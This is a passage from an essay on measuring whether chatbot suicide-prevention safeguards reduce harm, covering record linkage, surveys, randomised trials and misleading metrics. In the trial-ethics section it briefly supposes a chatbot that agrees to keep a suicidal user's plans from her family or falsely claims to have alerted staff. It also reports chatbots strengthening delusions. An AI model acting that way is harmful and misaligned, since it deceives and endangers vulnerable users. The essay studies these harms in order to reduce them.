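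Even a billion users would be too few to detect a very small effect. Detecting a fall of 1 percent would require almost 1.6 billion person-years in each group.

The developer should also compare only people who reached the point where the safeguard would have operated. If only a fifth of the users who die by suicide ever write anything that would trigger the safeguard, and it prevents a tenth of the deaths among that fifth, deaths across all users fall by 2 percent. A comparison of all users would then need about 390 million person-years in each group to detect the difference.

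A large developer has enough users for such a comparison but usually doesn't know which of them have died. It may have only an email address for each user, whereas the six health systems had names, dates of birth and insurance claims, and researchers linked their patients to government death records.

### Four ways to learn what happened

The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Source | Delay | Cost | Privacy risk | Main bias |
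|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of users who consent to follow-up | Weeks for surveys, longer for records | High per person | Moderate, because members agree but reveal a lot | Volunteers differ from other users, and people in crisis drop out |
| Linkage to death and hospital records by a trusted third party | Up to two years or more | High to set up, low per person | High if the matched file leaks | Accounts without real names, and false matches |
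| Survey after a flagged conversation | Hours or days | Low | Moderate, since someone else may see the question | People who came to the most harm don't answer |
| Coroners' data | Months or years | Low for the developer, higher for coroners | Moderate, mainly for bereaved families | Nobody checks every phone, and survivors are missing |

A panel gives the fullest picture of each person. Members could answer questions every three months about sleep, loneliness, self-harm and hospital visits, and let researchers read their chats. But many people don't answer even a single survey. AJMC reports that RAND, an American research organisation, invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 from an existing panel to answer questions about chatbots and mental health, and 1,009 did. Those who didn't answer may have been more or less troubled than those who did.

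Panels are also too small to count deaths. In a panel of 100,000 ordinary users, about ten suicides a year would be expected. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, describes a study in which physicians watched 100 patients use a medical chatbot before an appointment, ready to stop any session that became harmful. They stopped none, which is reassuring, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of sessions that need stopping could still be as high as about 3 percent.

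Record linkage can cover millions of people. It could work as follows.

1. The developer sends a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, each user's identifying details, a random study number and the group the user belongs to. It sends no conversations.
2. The third party matches the details to death and hospital records.
3. It deletes the identifying details and counts the events in each group.
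4. It gives the developer only totals, and withholds any small enough to identify someone.

The matching doesn't show the developer who died or give the third party access to chats, but a leak during the process would still expose people who had been treated for self-harm. The developer should ask for consent where it can, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

Poor matching can hide a real effect. Suppose the true death rate falls from 10 to 9 per 100,000, but the matching wrongly links 10 living users per 100,000 to somebody else's death. The measured rate would fall from 20 to 19, so a 10 percent improvement would look like 5 percent, and the study would need twice as many people to detect it. Asking users for a full name and date of birth would reduce these errors but make a data leak more damaging.

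Surveys after flagged conversations are the quickest source of data. The next day, the app could ask whether the user had contacted anyone and whether the chatbot had made that easier or harder. If 1,000 people receive the question, 200 answer and 150 say the chatbot helped, the developer should report that those 150 are 75 percent of respondents but only 15 percent of the people asked. The developer also needs trained staff ready to respond, because some answers will come from people in immediate danger.

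Coroners can find deaths that no company knows about, especially if they routinely ask whether the person had used a chatbot in the last month. However, Yarborough and colleagues point out that official figures probably undercount suicides, because coroners need strong proof of intent. The count of chatbot cases might also rise only because more coroners had begun to ask. About half of American adults use a chatbot, so a finding that 40 percent of people who died had used one would mean little without the figure for similar people who lived.

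### What health records have shown so far

Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in central Denmark, written from September 2022 to June 2025, for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Only 126 patients' records mentioned chatbots. In 38 cases, the researchers judged that chatbot use might have made the illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

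The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the total, but that is not a rate of harm, because the clinicians had not asked every patient about chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that patients often don't disclose their chatbot use. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" but thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the increase over time. The study could not show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

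*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. Of 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, raters judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", so a keyword search alone would have more than doubled the apparent number of cases. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 17 (about 61 percent) were having their first psychotic episode. This is a worrying sign that people without a diagnosis may be vulnerable, but the numbers are small.

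The researchers note that most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence against that model because more than half of the search period fell after its release, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were growing.

Neither search joined medical records to a developer's own logs. UCSF (2026) announced a study with Stanford that comes closer by comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment histories. Karthik Sarma, one of the researchers, hopes to find markers of an acute crisis in the logs. He says heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness, may trigger an illness that would not otherwise have occurred, or may worsen one that was already developing. Dated logs would help distinguish these possibilities by showing whether the heavy use came before the first symptoms.

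Surveys of AI use and depression show why the order of events matters. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users of AI had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Roy Perlis and colleagues later used repeated surveys of one group of people to imitate a clinical trial and found no evidence that regular use caused depressive symptoms. The earlier association may exist because people who were already depressed used AI more. But the researchers could not rule out substantial effects in a very small group, and user-harm incidents may well come from such a group.

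### Designs that could show cause

A randomised trial would be a good way for Ruth's fictional developer to decide whether to lower its threshold for showing crisis resources from 0.70 to 0.65. The first time an account sends a message that scores between 0.65 and 0.70, software randomly assigns the account to the old threshold or the new one. The trial therefore includes only users for whom the choice of threshold makes a difference, and because assignment is random, later differences in harm between the two groups would probably come from the threshold.

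In a staggered rollout, everybody gets the safeguard, in a random order. The developer might divide its accounts into six groups and add one each month, comparing the accounts that have the safeguard with those still waiting. The Washington primary care trial used the same principle with clinics. Analysts must adjust for calendar time, because more people have the safeguard in later months, and those months may differ in other ways, such as a new model or a public tragedy. One person may also have accounts in two groups, which would make the safeguard look less effective than it is.

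When a change has already reached everyone, as with OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, researchers can fall back on an interrupted time series. With linked hospital records, they could compare the monthly rate of self-harm among users before and after the change. But developers change their products so often that the effect of one change is usually hard to separate from the effects of others. Yarborough and colleagues had planned to use health systems that had not yet adopted a measure as controls, but the systems' earlier trends differed too much. A developer can avoid that problem by choosing at random which users get a change first.

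One objection to a trial is that it withholds a safeguard from people who may be about to die. A doctor would not leave half of her suicidal patients without help for the sake of research, and chatbot users have not volunteered for an experiment.

Withholding a change from some users in a trial is easier to justify when its benefit is uncertain. People who score between 0.65 and 0.70 currently see no crisis resources, so the trial takes nothing away from them. The new threshold might even do harm, since some Gold Coast patients held back their feelings when staff seemed to be ticking boxes. Companies also commonly release features in stages for technical reasons. If some users must wait anyway, choosing the order at random puts them at no further disadvantage and lets everyone learn from the delay.

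These replies fail when the developer already has strong evidence. If replays show that a fault makes a chatbot agree to keep a suicidal user's plans from her family, or falsely claim to have alerted staff, the developer should fix it for everyone immediately. A trial is defensible only if informed people disagree about which version is safer. An independent ethics board should decide whether they do, because the company may prefer the cheaper answer.

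Consent is a harder problem, because asking someone for permission during a crisis would be intrusive and might change what they write next. The developer could instead explain its trials when people open an account and let them opt out. Few will read the explanation, so the board should approve only trials in which both groups keep every safeguard they already had.

Medical trials also rely on a monitoring committee that can stop the study if one group is doing badly. Death records can arrive up to two years late, so a committee relying on them would learn that more people in one group were dying long after it could have prevented those deaths. It therefore needs faster data from sources such as surveys and hospital visits, even though these are less complete.

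### How the figures can mislead

A developer can appear to reduce harm by driving users away. Suppose 1,000 suicidal users each have one conversation with GPT-5.5, and 167 of the conversations go badly, which is the rate Liao and colleagues found in simulations. The developer then adds an intrusive warning. The rate falls to 15 percent among the 900 users who stay, but the other 100 move to Replika, where 77 percent of conversations go badly. The developer now counts only 135 bad conversations, although the total across both products has risen to 212.

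The remedy is to keep everyone in the group they were first assigned to and count what happens to them even if they stop using the product. Linking users to hospital and death records makes this possible, because those records exist whether or not the person still has an account.

A drop in disclosures can also be mistaken for a drop in harm. If the number of users who mention suicide falls by a fifth after a change, fewer of them may be suicidal, or more of them may be keeping quiet. If an off-putting safeguard had stopped Rottenberg from confiding in ChatGPT, the developer's figures would have improved, but she might have told no one. Developers can survey users about whether they have held something back, though the most secretive may not answer.

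A new classifier can also change the count, so the developer should run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of messages for a few months.

Staff may also improve a measure without improving what it is meant to measure. In *DistressBench*, the median model met 8.3 percent of the criteria for safety disclaimers and the best model met 84.6 percent. A developer could raise its score quickly by adding a disclaimer to every reply, but users would soon stop reading them. Rein and colleagues also found that the length of replies affected their ranking. They keep half of their conversations private, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers. Developers can do the same with their internal tests, and can pair each target with a second measure that would show if the first had improved without helping users. For example, they could track how many users say they reached a person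 as well as how often the chatbot offers a crisis number.

### A minimum set of measures

Suppose Ruth's developer starts its trial of the lower threshold on 1 February 2027 and applies that threshold to everyone on 1 August, unless the early results are bad. It could track six measures and compare the last three between the trial's two groups.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Source | Review date |
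|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe test replies | Replies that clinicians judge unsafe | All replies in a hidden set of long conversations | Outside testers using the live product | 1 March 2027, then at every model update |
| Missed danger | Messages showing danger that triggered no safeguard | All messages that clinicians judge to show danger | Random sample of flagged and unflagged messages | 1 March 2027, then monthly |
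| Completed safeguards | Cases in which every required step ran | Cases in which the developer's rules required a step | System logs, checked by an auditor | 1 June 2027 |
| Contact with help | Users who say they reached a person | Everyone who received the survey, including those who didn't answer | Survey the day after entering the trial | 1 June 2027 |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | People treated between entering the trial and 1 August | Person-years from entry to 1 August, including people who left | Hospital records, linked by a third party | 1 February 2028 |
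| Suicide | Deaths between entering the trial and 1 August | The same person-years | Death records, linked by a third party | 1 August 2029 |

The June date is 120 days after the start, the minimum period for which American hospitals track a change after a sentinel event. The last date allows two years for death records to arrive. Before 1 August, the monitoring committee would have to rely on the surveys and any hospital data that had arrived.

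The developer should publish the table before the trial begins and commit to a response for each result. If more people in the lower-threshold group need hospital treatment for self-harm, the developer should restore the old threshold, even if test scores have improved. There will probably be too few deaths to judge this one change, so the third party should keep the totals and combine them across companies that have tried similar safeguards.
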